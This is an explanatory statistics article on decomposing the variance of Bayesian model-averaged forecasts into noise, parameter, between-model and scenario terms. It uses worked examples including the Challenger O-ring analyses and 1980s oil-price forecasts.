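# Dividing the variance of a Bayesian prediction between noise, parameters, models and scenarios

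## Predictions, their variance and the law of total variance

In Bayesian statistics, a forecast is a probability distribution over the values a future quantity might take, such as next year's oil price or tomorrow's electricity use in a building. Often several statistical models could produce the forecast, and the forecaster averages their forecasts, weighting each model by how well the data support it. The averaged forecast is uncertain because the outcome would be noisy even if the right model were known, and because the models disagree about the outcome's mean. The law of total variance, a theorem of elementary probability, splits the forecast's variance exactly into one part for each source of uncertainty.

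Splitting the variance is useful because forecasts with the same overall uncertainty can call for different responses. Suppose two hydrologists are equally unsure of next spring's peak flow on their rivers. The first trusts a single well-tested model of an erratic river. The second has two models, each fairly precise, whose central forecasts are far apart. More measurements should help the second hydrologist, since the data will tend to favour one model and narrow the overall forecast. The first could measure for another ten years and find the next peak about as hard to predict as before.

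In *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, Draper (1995) wrote that analysts usually search the data for a single best model and then proceed as if they knew it to be correct. This in effect sets the part of the variance due to disagreement between models to zero. He proposed a "model uncertainty audit", in which the analyst works out how much of the overall uncertainty comes from within the candidate models and how much from the choice among them.

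### Basic terms

A random variable is a quantity with a probability attached to each of its possible values. Write Y for the quantity to forecast. Its mean, E[Y], is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. Its variance is the expected squared distance from the mean:

Var(Y) = E[(Y − E[Y])²] = E[Y²] − (E[Y])²

Multiplying out the square gives the right-hand form, which the proof below uses. The standard deviation (SD) is the square root of the variance. It has the same units as Y, so it is easier to picture.

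Conditioning on a random variable V means recomputing the mean and variance of Y as if V had a particular value. The resulting mean, E[Y|V], and variance, Var(Y|V), depend on V, so as long as V is uncertain they are random variables with means and variances of their own. The University of Texas' teaching handout *Conditional and Marginal Means and Variances* illustrates this with heights. If we pick a person at random and write down the average height for that person's sex instead of the person's own height, the number varies from draw to draw but has only two possible values.

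A model is a set of assumptions about how the data and the outcome arise, and a parameter is a number that those assumptions leave open. For example, a model's structure might include the assumption that peak flow rises in a straight line with winter snowfall. The slope of that line is a parameter, and it has no meaning without the structure. A Bayesian assigns probabilities to both models and parameters. The prior distribution gives the probabilities before the data come in, and the posterior distribution gives them afterwards. Bayes' rule produces the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed data under it, then rescaling so that the total is one.

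For data x and candidate models M₁, M₂ and so on, the predictive distribution is the average

p(y|x) = Σᵢ p(Mᵢ|x) p(y|x, Mᵢ)

where the weights p(Mᵢ|x) are the models' posterior probabilities. Inside each p(y|x, Mᵢ) a similar average runs over that model's parameters. The variance of this distribution is the predictive variance. Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance*, stress that the data, the models and the priors together fix this number. Any way of splitting it can only share out the same total.

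### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The literature on where uncertainty comes from mostly describes it as aleatoric or epistemic. "Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge (TU Delft, *Uncertainty Classification*). The distinction is nearly as old as probability theory. Fox and Ülkümen (2011) find aleatoric uncertainty in Pascal's work with Fermat on how to divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, and epistemic uncertainty in his treatment, soon afterwards, of belief in God as a wager on something that is either true or false.

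Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from inherently random effects, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and which further information can in principle remove. They introduce the distinction with someone who speaks no Swahili and may be as unsure whether the word "kichwa" means head or tail as whether a coin will land heads or tails. Checking a dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word, but no available information would remove the uncertainty about the coin. They also borrow an example from weather forecasting, in which a forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50 percent, or may put it at 20 percent while having too little data to trust that figure.

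In a forecast that averages over models, aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, is the uncertainty that would remain if the forecaster knew the right model and its parameters. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which parameters, model or scenario is right. A scenario is an assumed course for outside conditions such as economic growth.

The meanings of "aleatory" and "epistemic" are contested. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it and aleatory otherwise, so the classification depends on the modeller. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that machine-learning researchers use the pair for more quantities than two words can distinguish. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in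 which no amount of further data from the usual source reduces epistemic uncertainty, but one observation from another source removes it. The hydrologist with two models therefore needs measurements that the models predict differently.

### The law and its proof

Let Y have a finite variance, and let V be any random variable that has a joint distribution with Y. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|V)] + Var(E[Y|V])

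The proof needs one other fact, the law of total expectation, E[E[Y|V]] = E[Y]. In the height example, weighting the men's average and the women's average by the shares of men and women in the population gives the average height of everybody.

Begin with the formula for the variance, applied at a fixed value of V and rearranged:

E[Y²|V] = Var(Y|V) + (E[Y|V])²

Take the mean of both sides over V. By the law of total expectation, the left side becomes E[Y²]:

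E[Y²] = E[Var(Y|V)] + E[(E[Y|V])²]

Subtracting (E[Y])² from both sides turns the left side into Var(Y). On the right, E[Y|V] is a random variable with mean E[Y], so E[(E[Y|V])²] − (E[Y])² is its variance, and the law follows. The derivation is exact and does not assume any normal distribution.

The term E[Var(Y|V)] is the average of the variances of Y at each value of V. The term Var(E[Y|V]) is the variance of the means of Y at each value of V. Suppose that Y is the height of a person picked at random from the whole world and V is the person's country. Then, as the online textbook page *Conditional Expectation (Revisited) and Conditional Variance* explains, the first term is the average of the variances inside countries, and the second is the variance between the countries' average heights.

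The average of the conditional variances can be smaller than the total variance because it omits the variance of the conditional means. Blitzstein and Hwang, in the textbook chapter *Conditional expectation*, give an example that amounts to a fair coin scored 0 or 1, which has a variance of 1/4. Let Y be the score and V record how the coin landed. Given V, the score is known, so both conditional variances are zero and so is their average. The variance of the conditional means is the full 1/4. The chapter also interprets the law geometrically. The error Y − E[Y|V] is uncorrelated with every function of V, including E[Y|V] itself, so the two pieces of Y are at right angles and their squared lengths add as in Pythagoras' theorem.

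Statisticians often call the average variance "unexplained" and the variance of the means "explained". Those names suit a V that one can observe, such as a person's age. If V is the identity of the right model, the forecaster has not observed it, so the "explained" part is still uncertainty.

### Two models that disagree

Suppose model A forecasts a mean of 10 with an SD of 2, and model B a mean of 16 with an SD of 4. The forecaster knows the parameters of both models, so each SD reflects only noise. If the models have equal weights, the mean forecast is 13. The models' variances are 4 and 16, which average 10. Each model's mean is 3 away from 13, so the variance of the means is 9. The predictive variance is 10 + 9 = 19, which is more than the variance of either model.

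The average of the models' variances is the within-model variance, and the variance of their means is the between-model term. For two models the between-model term equals the product of the two weights times the squared gap between the means, here 0.5 × 0.5 × 36. Changing the weights changes everything else, although both models stay exactly as they were:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Mean forecast | Within-model variance | Between-model term | Predictive variance |
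|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 13 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 11.2 | 6.4 | 5.76 | 12.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 14.8 | 13.6 | 5.76 | 19.36 |

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the within-model variance shrinks because the less noisy model counts for more, and the between-model variance shrinks because there is less doubt about which model is right. The between-model share of the total happens to stay at 9/19, or 47 percent, with these numbers. Reversing the weights lowers it to 30 percent. The share of variance attributed to disagreement between models therefore depends partly on the weights.

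The split also depends on what V includes. *Correctness and Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian TSK Fuzzy Regression* (2026), which tests a prediction method built from if-then rules, applies the law to many random draws from the posterior. Each draw contains a set of rules and a set of parameter values. The paper labels the average noise variance over the draws "aleatoric" and the variance of the mean forecasts over the draws "model uncertainty". Because V includes the parameters here, "model uncertainty" covers uncertainty about parameters as well as disagreement between sets of rules. If V were the set of rules alone, the parameter uncertainty would be in the other term, with the noise variance.

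The same arithmetic makes precise the claim that disagreement should shrink as the models are tested further. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the predictive variance is 12.16. It falls to 4 if tests establish that A is right and rises to 16 if they establish that B is right. The probability-weighted average of these results is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 16 = 6.4, the within-model variance. In general, the variance of the means cannot be negative, so Var(Y) is never smaller than E[Var(Y|V)]. Learning V therefore reduces the variance on average, although it may increase it in a particular case.

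Surprising data can have this effect in ordinary problems too, such as estimating a success rate (*Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?*, 2026, a post on John D. Cook's blog). If all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the start, three successes in a row reduce the posterior variance of the rate from 0.083 to 0.027, and a failure on the fourth trial raises it to 0.032. A reader's comment under *Adding more information can make the variance go up* (2011), on Andrew Gelman's blog, gives an example from election forecasting. Another poll usually makes the forecast more certain, but a poll showing that opinion is more volatile than the model assumed can make it less certain, because more volatile opinion can move further before election day.

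### Why start with variance

Variance is the natural first measure of a forecast's uncertainty because it answers a question that forecasters already ask: how large an error should one expect? Suppose the forecaster must name a single number a and pays a penalty equal to the squared error. The expected penalty is

E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (a − E[Y])²

The best choice of a is the mean forecast, and its expected penalty is the variance. In the example with equal weights, choosing 13 gives an expected squared error of 19, while choosing model A's 10 gives 28. Bickford Smith and colleagues treat this as one case of a general rule that each penalty has a corresponding measure of uncertainty. For example, a logarithmic penalty on a probabilistic forecast leads to entropy. They also warn that such an expectation is subjective. The figure of 19 uses the forecaster's own probabilities, and if neither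 A nor B resembles the real process, the actual squared errors may be far larger.

Variance also sets the width of a prediction interval, the range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. About 95 percent of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 SDs of its mean. The equally weighted forecast has an SD of √19, or about 4.4, so its interval runs from roughly 4.5 to 21.5. Averaging the two variances and leaving out the disagreement between the models would give an SD of √10 and an interval from 6.8 to 19.2. If each model's own forecast is normal, the wider interval contains about 96 percent of the averaged distribution and the narrower one only 86 percent. The disagreement makes up 47 percent of the variance, but leaving it out shortens the interval by only 27 percent, because the width is proportional to the square root of the variance.

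Chaudhuri and colleagues use the terms of the law to find out why an interval is as wide as it is. They note that computing an interval from a variance relies on the predictive distribution being close to normal, which an average of models may not be. The distribution in the example peaks near 10 and has a long right tail, so an interval centred on 13 leaves out more probability above than below. *Correctness and Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian TSK Fuzzy Regression* avoids the problem by taking the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averaged distribution directly, and uses the variance only to divide the uncertainty among its sources.

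## Unknown parameters and competing models

Models A and B in the last section had known parameters, so the variance of each model's forecast came only from noise. Most forecasters have to estimate a model's parameters from data, and the error in the estimates adds to the variance of the forecast. With one model and one unknown parameter, the law of total variance gives the exact size of this addition.

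### One model with an unknown mean

Suppose a machine fills bags with flour, and the weights are normally distributed with unknown mean μ and known variance s². A forecaster has a normal prior for μ, with mean m and variance t². After the forecaster weighs n bags, what is the variance of the forecast for the weight Y of the next one?

When V in the law is μ, the next bag's weight has mean μ and variance s² given V. Since s² doesn't depend on μ, its average is also s², which is the noise term. The variance of the means is the posterior variance of μ, which is the parameter term.

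Bayes' rule supplies the posterior variance. The prior density of μ times the density of the observed weights y₁, …, yₙ is proportional to the exponential of

−½ [ Σᵢ(yᵢ − μ)²/s² + (μ − m)²/t² ]

Multiplying out the squares gives μ² the coefficient n/s² + 1/t² inside the bracket. In a normal density with variance v, the coefficient in that place is 1/v. The posterior is therefore normal with variance 1/(n/s² + 1/t²), and

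Var(Y|x) = s² + 1/(n/s² + 1/t²)

Chaudhuri and colleagues use this as their opening example. Each bag adds 1/s² to the denominator of the parameter term, which starts at 1/t². With s² = t² = 4, in squared grams, the terms are:

| Bags weighed | Noise term | Parameter term | Predictive variance | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | mean ± 5.5 g |
| 9 | 4 | 0.4 | 4.4 | mean ± 4.1 g |
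| 99 | 4 | 0.04 | 4.04 | mean ± 3.9 g |

Weighing the first nine bags removes 90 percent of the parameter term and takes 1.4 grams off each side of the interval. Weighing the next ninety removes 90 percent of the remainder but takes off less than 0.2 grams. No amount of weighing brings the interval below ± 3.92 grams. Draper makes the same point about large samples in general. Parameter uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/n while total uncertainty stays about the same size, so a forecaster with plenty of data can often plug in the best estimates and ignore their error.

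The weights do not appear in the formula, so the forecaster can calculate the variance before weighing any bags. This is a peculiarity of the normal model with known noise. By contrast, if calls to a helpline follow a Poisson distribution, the variance of the hourly count equals its unknown average rate. A gamma prior with shape 2 and rate 1, followed by 38 calls in nine hours, gives a noise term of 40/10 = 4 and a parameter term of 40/10² = 0.4, the same values as in the flour example. With 58 calls, the terms would have been 6 and 0.6. In this model the noise term is also an estimate, and new data can raise it.

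The flour example works similarly if s² is also unknown. The usual prior carries as much information about the mean as k earlier bags would. With this prior, the noise term is the posterior average of s², and the parameter term is that average divided by n + k. Uncertainty about s² adds no separate term, because changing s² does not change the mean forecast.

### A single yes-or-no event

For an event that either happens or does not, score Y as 1 or 0 and let p be its unknown probability. Given p, the mean of Y is p and its variance is p(1 − p), so the law gives

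Var(Y) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The forecaster would announce the probability q, the average of p. Since E[p²] = q² + Var(p), the noise term E[p(1 − p)] equals q(1 − q) − Var(p). Adding the parameter term Var(p) gives a total of q(1 − q). The announced probability therefore determines the predictive variance, but not how much of it comes from noise and how much from uncertainty about p.

The beta distribution is a standard way to describe beliefs about p. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b) and variance ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1)), and larger values of a and b describe firmer beliefs. Under Beta(1,1), all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Under Beta(100,100), p is almost certainly between 0.4 and 0.6. Both forecasters announce a probability of one half, and both have a predictive variance of 1/4:

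| Belief about p | Noise term | Parameter term | Predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 1/6 ≈ 0.1667 | 1/12 ≈ 0.0833 | 0.25 |
| Beta(100,100) | 0.2488 | 0.0012 | 0.25 |

The two forecasters would accept the same bets on this one event, but their forecasts differ when there is more than one. If the event happens once, the forecaster with the flat belief raises the probability for the next trial from 0.5 to 0.667, and the other raises it to 0.502.

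They also disagree about totals. For the number of successes in m trials that share the same p, the terms are

noise: m · ab/((a + b)(a + b + 1))

parameters: m² · ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1))

Chaudhuri and colleagues derive both the noise and parameter terms, but their printed noise term omits the factor a + b from its denominator, so the two terms do not add up to the correct total. Noise variance grows with m because chance successes and failures partly cancel. Parameter variance grows with m² because an error in p shifts the prediction for every trial in the same direction. For 100 trials, the flat belief gives a noise variance of 17 and a parameter variance of 833, for a total of 850 and an SD of 29 successes. Beta(100,100) gives 25 + 12 = 37, an SD of 6.

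### Weighing several models

The discussion so far has treated the model as certain. Draper criticises the habit of searching the data for a single best model, which makes the chosen model look better than it is. He cites a simulation by Adams (1991), who applied 114 strategies for building a regression model to data in which the outcome was unrelated to the predictors. The p-value from the test of overall fit should have averaged 0.5, but it averaged below 0.01 for every strategy that chose its variables by one of two common selection methods.

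The alternative is the weighted average of forecasts from the last section, known as Bayesian model averaging. Bayes' rule gives the weights:

p(Mᵢ|x) = p(Mᵢ) p(x|Mᵢ) / Σⱼ p(Mⱼ) p(x|Mⱼ)

Here p(Mᵢ) is the model's prior weight, and p(x|Mᵢ) measures how well it fits. The measure is an average over the model's parameters θ, not the fit at their best values:

p(x|Mᵢ) = ∫ p(x|θ, Mᵢ) p(θ|Mᵢ) dθ

A flexible model can match many data sets for some value of θ, but most values match the actual data badly, and they drag the average down. For large samples Draper uses the approximation

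log p(x|Mᵢ) ≈ log Lᵢ − (kᵢ/2) log(n/2π)

where Lᵢ is the probability of the data at the best-fitting parameter values, kᵢ is the number of parameters and n the number of observations. An extra parameter therefore has to improve the fit by a certain factor before it adds to the model's weight. The Bayesian information criterion, a widely used score for comparing models, rests on almost the same formula but usually omits the 2π.

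Prior weights are harder to justify. A model with a prior weight of zero keeps a weight of zero whatever the data, which is a reason to include many models. But no list can include every possible model. As Draper points out, a completely general model of ten yes-or-no observations has 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 free probabilities, far too many to estimate from ten observations. He advises starting from a reasonable model and adding alternatives that would have a high posterior probability and whose predictions differ substantially from the starting model's.

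Write wᵢ for the posterior weights, μᵢ and σᵢ² for the mean and variance of each model's forecast, and μ̄ for the weighted average of the means. With V as the identity of the model, the law gives

Var(Y|x) = Σᵢ wᵢσᵢ² + Σᵢ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄)²

The two sums are the within-model variance and the between-model term. Each σᵢ² still mixes noise with parameter uncertainty. Applying the law again inside each model, this time with V as the parameters, separates them:

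Var(Y|x) = Σᵢ wᵢ E[Var(Y|θ, Mᵢ)] + Σᵢ wᵢ Var(E[Y|θ, Mᵢ]) + Σᵢ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄)²

These are, in order, the noise, parameter and between-model terms. In the earlier example, models A and B have means of 10 and 16, noise variances of 4 and 16, and equal weights. If errors in estimating their parameters add 0.4 to the variance of A's forecast and 1.6 to B's, the total variance is 10 + 1 + 9 = 20.

Dustin and Clarke (2021) observe in *Testing for the Important Components of Predictive Variance* that the between-model term is zero if one model has all the weight or if all the models with weight have the same mean forecast. Chaudhuri and colleagues interpret a small term as a sign that the choice of model matters little for prediction, which is true of the mean forecast but not always of the interval. If A and B both had a mean of 13, the term would be zero, but B's interval would still be twice as wide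 as A's.

### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded shortly after take-off. Investigators traced the explosion to one of the six field joints that held together the sections of its two booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints. The night before the launch, engineers and managers had discussed whether cold would make the rings more likely to fail. The forecast for launch time was 31°F, and the shuttle had launched 23 times before, never below 53°F.

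Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) used the data from those flights to estimate p, the probability that a joint's primary O-ring would erode at 31°F. Erosion is one of the two kinds of damage that together make a ring fail. They treated the 23 flights with six joints each as 138 independent yes-or-no observations. After checking several alternatives, they chose a single model, a logistic regression on temperature. Their distribution for p had a mean of 0.88 and a variance of 0.028. Draper notes that this distribution is about as informative as having observed three joints at 31°F. It seemed to him too confident for a temperature 22 degrees below any in the data.

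Draper reanalysed the same data with six models. Three use temperature alone and differ only in the link function (logit, probit or complementary log-log), the curve that turns a straight line in temperature into a probability between 0 and 1. Two more use the logit and add a second term to temperature. One adds the pressure at which technicians had tested the joints for leaks, and the other adds the square of the temperature. The sixth leaves temperature out, in line with the view of some of those involved in the launch decision. Draper gave all six equal prior weights.

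Multiplying each model's variance, and its squared distance from the average, by its weight shows where the two terms come from:

| Model | Weight | Mean of p | Variance of p | Share of within-model variance | Share of between-model term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log, temperature | 0.282 | 0.971 | 0.0090 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Logit, temperature | 0.286 | 0.900 | 0.0227 | 0.0065 | 0.0001 |
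| Probit, temperature | 0.300 | 0.854 | 0.0327 | 0.0098 | 0.0002 |
| Logit, temperature and pressure | 0.064 | 0.878 | 0.0307 | 0.0020 | 0.0000 |
| Logit, temperature and its square | 0.063 | 0.537 | 0.2040 | 0.0129 | 0.0073 |
| No temperature effect | 0.005 | 0.051 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 | 0.0034 |
| All six | 1 | 0.878 | | 0.0337 | 0.0135 |

Draper's own figures are 0.0338 + 0.0135 = 0.0473, and the small difference is due to rounding. The average forecast is almost the same as in the single-model analysis, but the variance is 1.7 times as large. The 90 percent interval for p widens from 0.5–1 to 0.33–1. Draper agrees with the earlier authors that the available data already showed the launch was unacceptably risky, and the wider distribution strengthens that conclusion.

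Models with little weight account for much of the variance in the table. The quadratic model, which includes the square of the temperature, has 6.3 percent of the weight but accounts for 38 percent of the within-model variance and 54 percent of the between-model term. The no-effect model has half a percent of the weight but accounts for another quarter of the between-model term, because its forecast is so far from the rest. It puts the risk at 31°F at about one in twenty, the same as on any other day.

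If these two models were removed and the other four weights rescaled to sum to one, the within-model variance would be 0.022 and the between-model variance only 0.002. The total, 0.0245, would be lower than in the 1989 analysis. So adding models does not always increase the variance. Averaging only the logit and complementary log-log models of temperature gives a variance of 0.017, compared with 0.0227 for the logit model alone, because the complementary log-log model's prediction has a smaller variance and is close to the logit model's.

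The quadratic model has little weight mainly because it has an extra parameter. It fits about as well as the other models with a temperature effect, which all give almost identical curves over the range of the data and diverge only at colder temperatures. With 138 observations, Draper's approximation multiplies a model's weight by √(2π/138) ≈ 0.21 for each extra parameter. The quadratic model has one more parameter than the plain logit model and 0.22 times its weight, so the penalty for that parameter accounts for nearly all of the reduction. The no-effect model has one parameter fewer than the logit model but still gets a tiny weight, which implies that the data are more than 200 times less probable under it than under the logit model.

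The flight data are therefore strong evidence against the no-effect model, but they don't determine the shape of the curve below 53°F, where the result depends on the prior weights. Draper reports that doubling or halving any of these weights leaves his conclusions qualitatively the same, but the total variance can change considerably. Halving the quadratic model's weight lowers it from 0.047 to 0.038, and doubling the weight raises it to 0.063.

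One could also argue for excluding the quadratic model in its present form, because it allows the risk of erosion to fall again in severe cold. The engineering evidence that Draper cites suggests that the risk rises steadily as rubber gets colder. The model's distribution for p has two peaks, near 0 and near 1, with almost half of the probability below 0.5. A version in which the risk could only rise as the temperature fell would probably have a higher mean and a much smaller variance, so both terms of the variance would shrink.

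### Forecasting the probability or the outcome

The target in this analysis is the probability p, not whether a joint erodes. Once the model and its parameters are fixed, p is a fixed number with no variance, so the noise term is zero and the within-model variance of 0.0338 is entirely parameter uncertainty. Test firings at 31°F could have reduced both this variance and the between-model term.

Chaudhuri and colleagues, in an early draft of their paper, note that Draper's analysis is predictive only in the sense that p determines how one would forecast an outcome. Draper's table contains enough information to analyze the outcome itself. For a single joint, scored 1 if its primary ring erodes and 0 if not, the predictive variance is 0.878 × 0.122 = 0.107. The contributions from parameter uncertainty and disagreement between models are the same as in the analysis of p, and noise makes up the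 rest.

For the number of eroded joints out of six, the noise term is six times as large as for a single joint, and the other two terms are 6² = 36 times as large, as in the repeated trials above. This assumes that the joints erode independently given p.

| Target | Noise | Parameters | Models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0 | 0.034 | 0.0135 | 0.047 |
| One joint | 0.060 | 0.034 | 0.0135 | 0.107 |
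| Number of joints out of six | 0.36 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 2.06 |

Noise accounts for 56 percent of the variance in the forecast for one joint but 18 percent in the forecast for the count, although the data, models and weights are the same. A statement such as "most of the uncertainty is noise" is therefore incomplete without the quantity being forecast.

### Later analyses of the same launch

Draper expected that a longer list of models could increase the variance further. Dustin and Clarke (2022), in *Testing for the Important Components of Posterior Predictive Variance*, tried 24, combining the three link functions with the eight possible selections from temperature, its square and pressure. Applying the law to the link function and the selection of variables in turn gave them three terms:

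0.0147 (within models) + 0.0996 (variables) + 0.0017 (link functions) = 0.116

They say the total is almost three times Draper's, but it is closer to two and a half times. Their description of the six models he used also doesn't match his table. They conclude that the link function hardly matters and that the choice of variables accounts for 86 percent of the variance.

A disagreement this large between models requires substantial weight on models whose predictions differ from the majority's. If one group of models put p near 0.05 and the rest put it near 0.95, the smaller group would need about 14 percent of the weight to produce a variance of 0.0996, whereas Draper's no-effect model had half a percent.

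In the 2026 paper, Chaudhuri and colleagues, including Dustin and Clarke, repeated the exercise and obtained a very different split. They dropped one flight as an outlier and set the leak-check pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, its value for the Challenger launch. They also used 15 selections of variables, some without a constant term, and gave the coefficients a diffuse normal prior. They computed the estimates with a simulation that jumps between models as it runs.

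| Analysis | Flights | Models | Within models | Variables | Link functions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draper | 23 | 6 | 0.0338 | 0.0135, with links | included at left | 0.0473 |
| Dustin and Clarke | 23 | 24 | 0.0147 | 0.0996 | 0.0017 | 0.1160 |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | 22 | 45 | 0.0721 | 0.0168 | 0.0064 | 0.0953 |

In all three analyses the variance is well above the 0.028 of the single-model analysis, and in the two later ones the link function contributes least. But the within-model share falls from 71 percent to 13 percent and then rises to 76 percent. Too much changed between the last two analyses to identify the cause of the rise. A reader relying on the 2022 figures would work on choosing the right variables, but the 2026 figures suggest that most of the uncertainty would remain even if the right variables were known.

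Part of the explanation may be that the analyst decides what counts as a parameter and what counts as a model. In Draper's quadratic model, the parameter values determine whether the risk rises or falls in the cold, so uncertainty about the direction counts as parameter uncertainty. Suppose Draper had split this model into two, one with all the parameter values that put p above 0.5 and the other with the rest, and had divided the prior weight to match. The predictive distribution and the total variance would be the same, but the between-model term would rise from 0.0135 to about 0.025, and the within-model variance would fall by the same amount.

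## Scenarios, models and noise in nested levels

The launch temperature was a given in all the Challenger models. When nobody knows such conditions in advance, forecasters often run every model under several scenarios. Each uncertain choice is then a level, with the scenario above the model and the model above its parameters.

The last section separated parameters from noise by applying the law of total variance again inside each model. The same step can add a level for scenarios.

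### Applying the law inside a scenario

Let S be the scenario and M the model. With V = S, the law gives

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|S)] + Var(E[Y|S])

The last term is the scenario term. The other is an average of variances, one for each scenario. Under any one scenario the forecast is still a weighted average over models, so the law applies to its variance too, this time with V = M:

Var(Y|S) = E[Var(Y|S, M) | S] + Var(E[Y|S, M] | S)

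The final "| S" means that the outer average and variance use the model weights for that scenario. Averaging this equation over the scenarios and putting the result into the first one gives three terms:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|S, M)] + E[Var(E[Y|S, M] | S)] + Var(E[Y|S])

To calculate them, write πᵢ for the probability of scenario i and wᵢⱼ for the weight of model j under that scenario. Let μᵢⱼ and σᵢⱼ² be the mean and variance of that model's forecast, μ̄ᵢ the average forecast under scenario i, and μ̄ the overall mean. Then

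within models: Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ σᵢⱼ²

between models: Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (μᵢⱼ − μ̄ᵢ)²

scenarios: Σᵢ πᵢ (μ̄ᵢ − μ̄)²

As before, the within-model variance includes any uncertainty about the parameters.

The between-model term measures how far each model's forecast is from the average forecast for the same scenario. Suppose two models both forecast a price of $40 under one scenario and $80 under another. The between-model term is zero because the two forecasts are the same within each scenario. If the scenarios are equally likely, the scenario term is 400.

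### Any number of levels

The step can be repeated for as many levels as the forecaster wants to distinguish. Call them V₁ to V_K, from the top down. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|V₁, …, V_K)] + Σₖ E[Var(E[Y|V₁, …, Vₖ] | V₁, …, Vₖ₋₁)] + Var(E[Y|V₁])

where the sum runs from k = 2 to K. Each new level splits the remaining average variance in two and leaves the other terms alone, so K levels produce K + 1 terms.

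One can also derive the formula by imagining that someone reveals the levels one at a time. Let m₀ be the mean forecast at the start and mₖ the mean forecast once the top k levels are known. The error of the original forecast is a sum of steps:

Y − m₀ = (m₁ − m₀) + (m₂ − m₁) + … + (m_K − m_{K−1}) + (Y − m_K)

Each bracket except the last is a revision of the mean forecast, and the last is the remaining error. Each bracket has a mean of zero given what is already known, so the brackets are uncorrelated and their variances, which are the K + 1 terms, add up to Var(Y).

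With scenarios, models and parameters as the levels, the four terms are:

| Source | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | from each scenario's average forecast to the overall mean |
| Models within scenarios | from each model's mean forecast to the average for its scenario |
| Parameters within models | from the forecast at each parameter value to the model's mean forecast |
| Noise | from the outcome to the forecast when scenario, model and parameters are all fixed |

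In their 2022 paper, Dustin and Clarke lay out the terms in a similar table and call the method a predictive analysis of variance. Ordinary analysis of variance splits the scatter of measurements in an experiment. In a crop trial, for example, it compares the differences between fertilisers with the scatter among plots given the same fertiliser. The predictive version replaces the counts of plots with probabilities. Its terms are not necessarily independent, so the standard significance tests do not apply.

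Dai and Ye (2015), in *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis for multiple scenarios and models*, apply the four-term version to groundwater. They note that the set of models can differ between scenarios, so one scenario might use models 1 and 2 and another models 1 and 3. They also class scenario uncertainty as aleatory rather than epistemic, which does not change the arithmetic.

An analyst who doesn't need to distinguish two neighbouring levels can merge them and add their terms. Putting the models above the scenarios generally changes the individual terms but not their total, which Dustin and Clarke (2024) describe as a conserved quantity in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*.

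### The price of oil in 1986

In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices from 1981 to 2020. The group ran ten econometric models under twelve scenarios, each with its own assumptions about supply, demand and growth. It described the "reference" scenario as a plausible median case. In its summary report, the group warned readers not to treat the reference projections as a forecast, but still concentrated on them. It concluded that prices would almost certainly rise and that the main uncertainty was how fast.

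Draper calculated that, under the report's reference scenario, the ten models' predictions for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel, and the spread between them implied a 90 percent range of $27 to $51. The actual price that year was about $13. Other forecasts at the time were similar to the models', and Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies invested $500 billion in the early 1980s based on such forecasts.

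The range of $27 to $51 reflects only the disagreement between models under one scenario. It gives the other eleven scenarios a probability of zero and assumes that each model's forecast would be exactly right if the model and scenario were right. Draper put both missing sources back. His predictive distribution for the 1986 price has a mean of about $46 and a variance of

354 (scenarios) + 363 (between models) + 178 (within models) = 895

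or an SD of about $30. By this account, scenarios and models each contribute about 40 percent of the variance, and the error of a single model under a known scenario contributes the remaining 20 percent.

Draper published each scenario's probability, its average forecast and the SD of the ten models' forecasts, which is enough to recalculate all three terms. The last three columns below show how much each scenario adds to each term. They are based on Draper's assumption that the SD of a single model's error is 25 percent of its forecast.

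| Scenario | Probability | Average forecast ($) | SD between models ($) | Scenario term | Between-model term | Within-model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reference | 0.32 | 39 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 32 |
| 2. Reduced oil demand | 0.08 | 33 | 8 | 14 | 5 | 6 |
| 3. Demand responds little to price | 0.08 | 54 | 22 | 5 | 39 | 17 |
| 4. 2 and 3 together | 0.04 | 42 | 16 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 5. Low economic growth | 0.08 | 34 | 7 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
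| 6. Slow growth of alternative energy | 0.08 | 41 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 7. Drop in OPEC production | 0.04 | 82 | 44 | 52 | 77 | 22 |
| 8. Technological breakthrough | 0.08 | 38 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 9. 3 and 7 together | 0.04 | 121 | 67 | 225 | 180 | 48 |
| 10. Optimistic | 0.04 | 29 | 5 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
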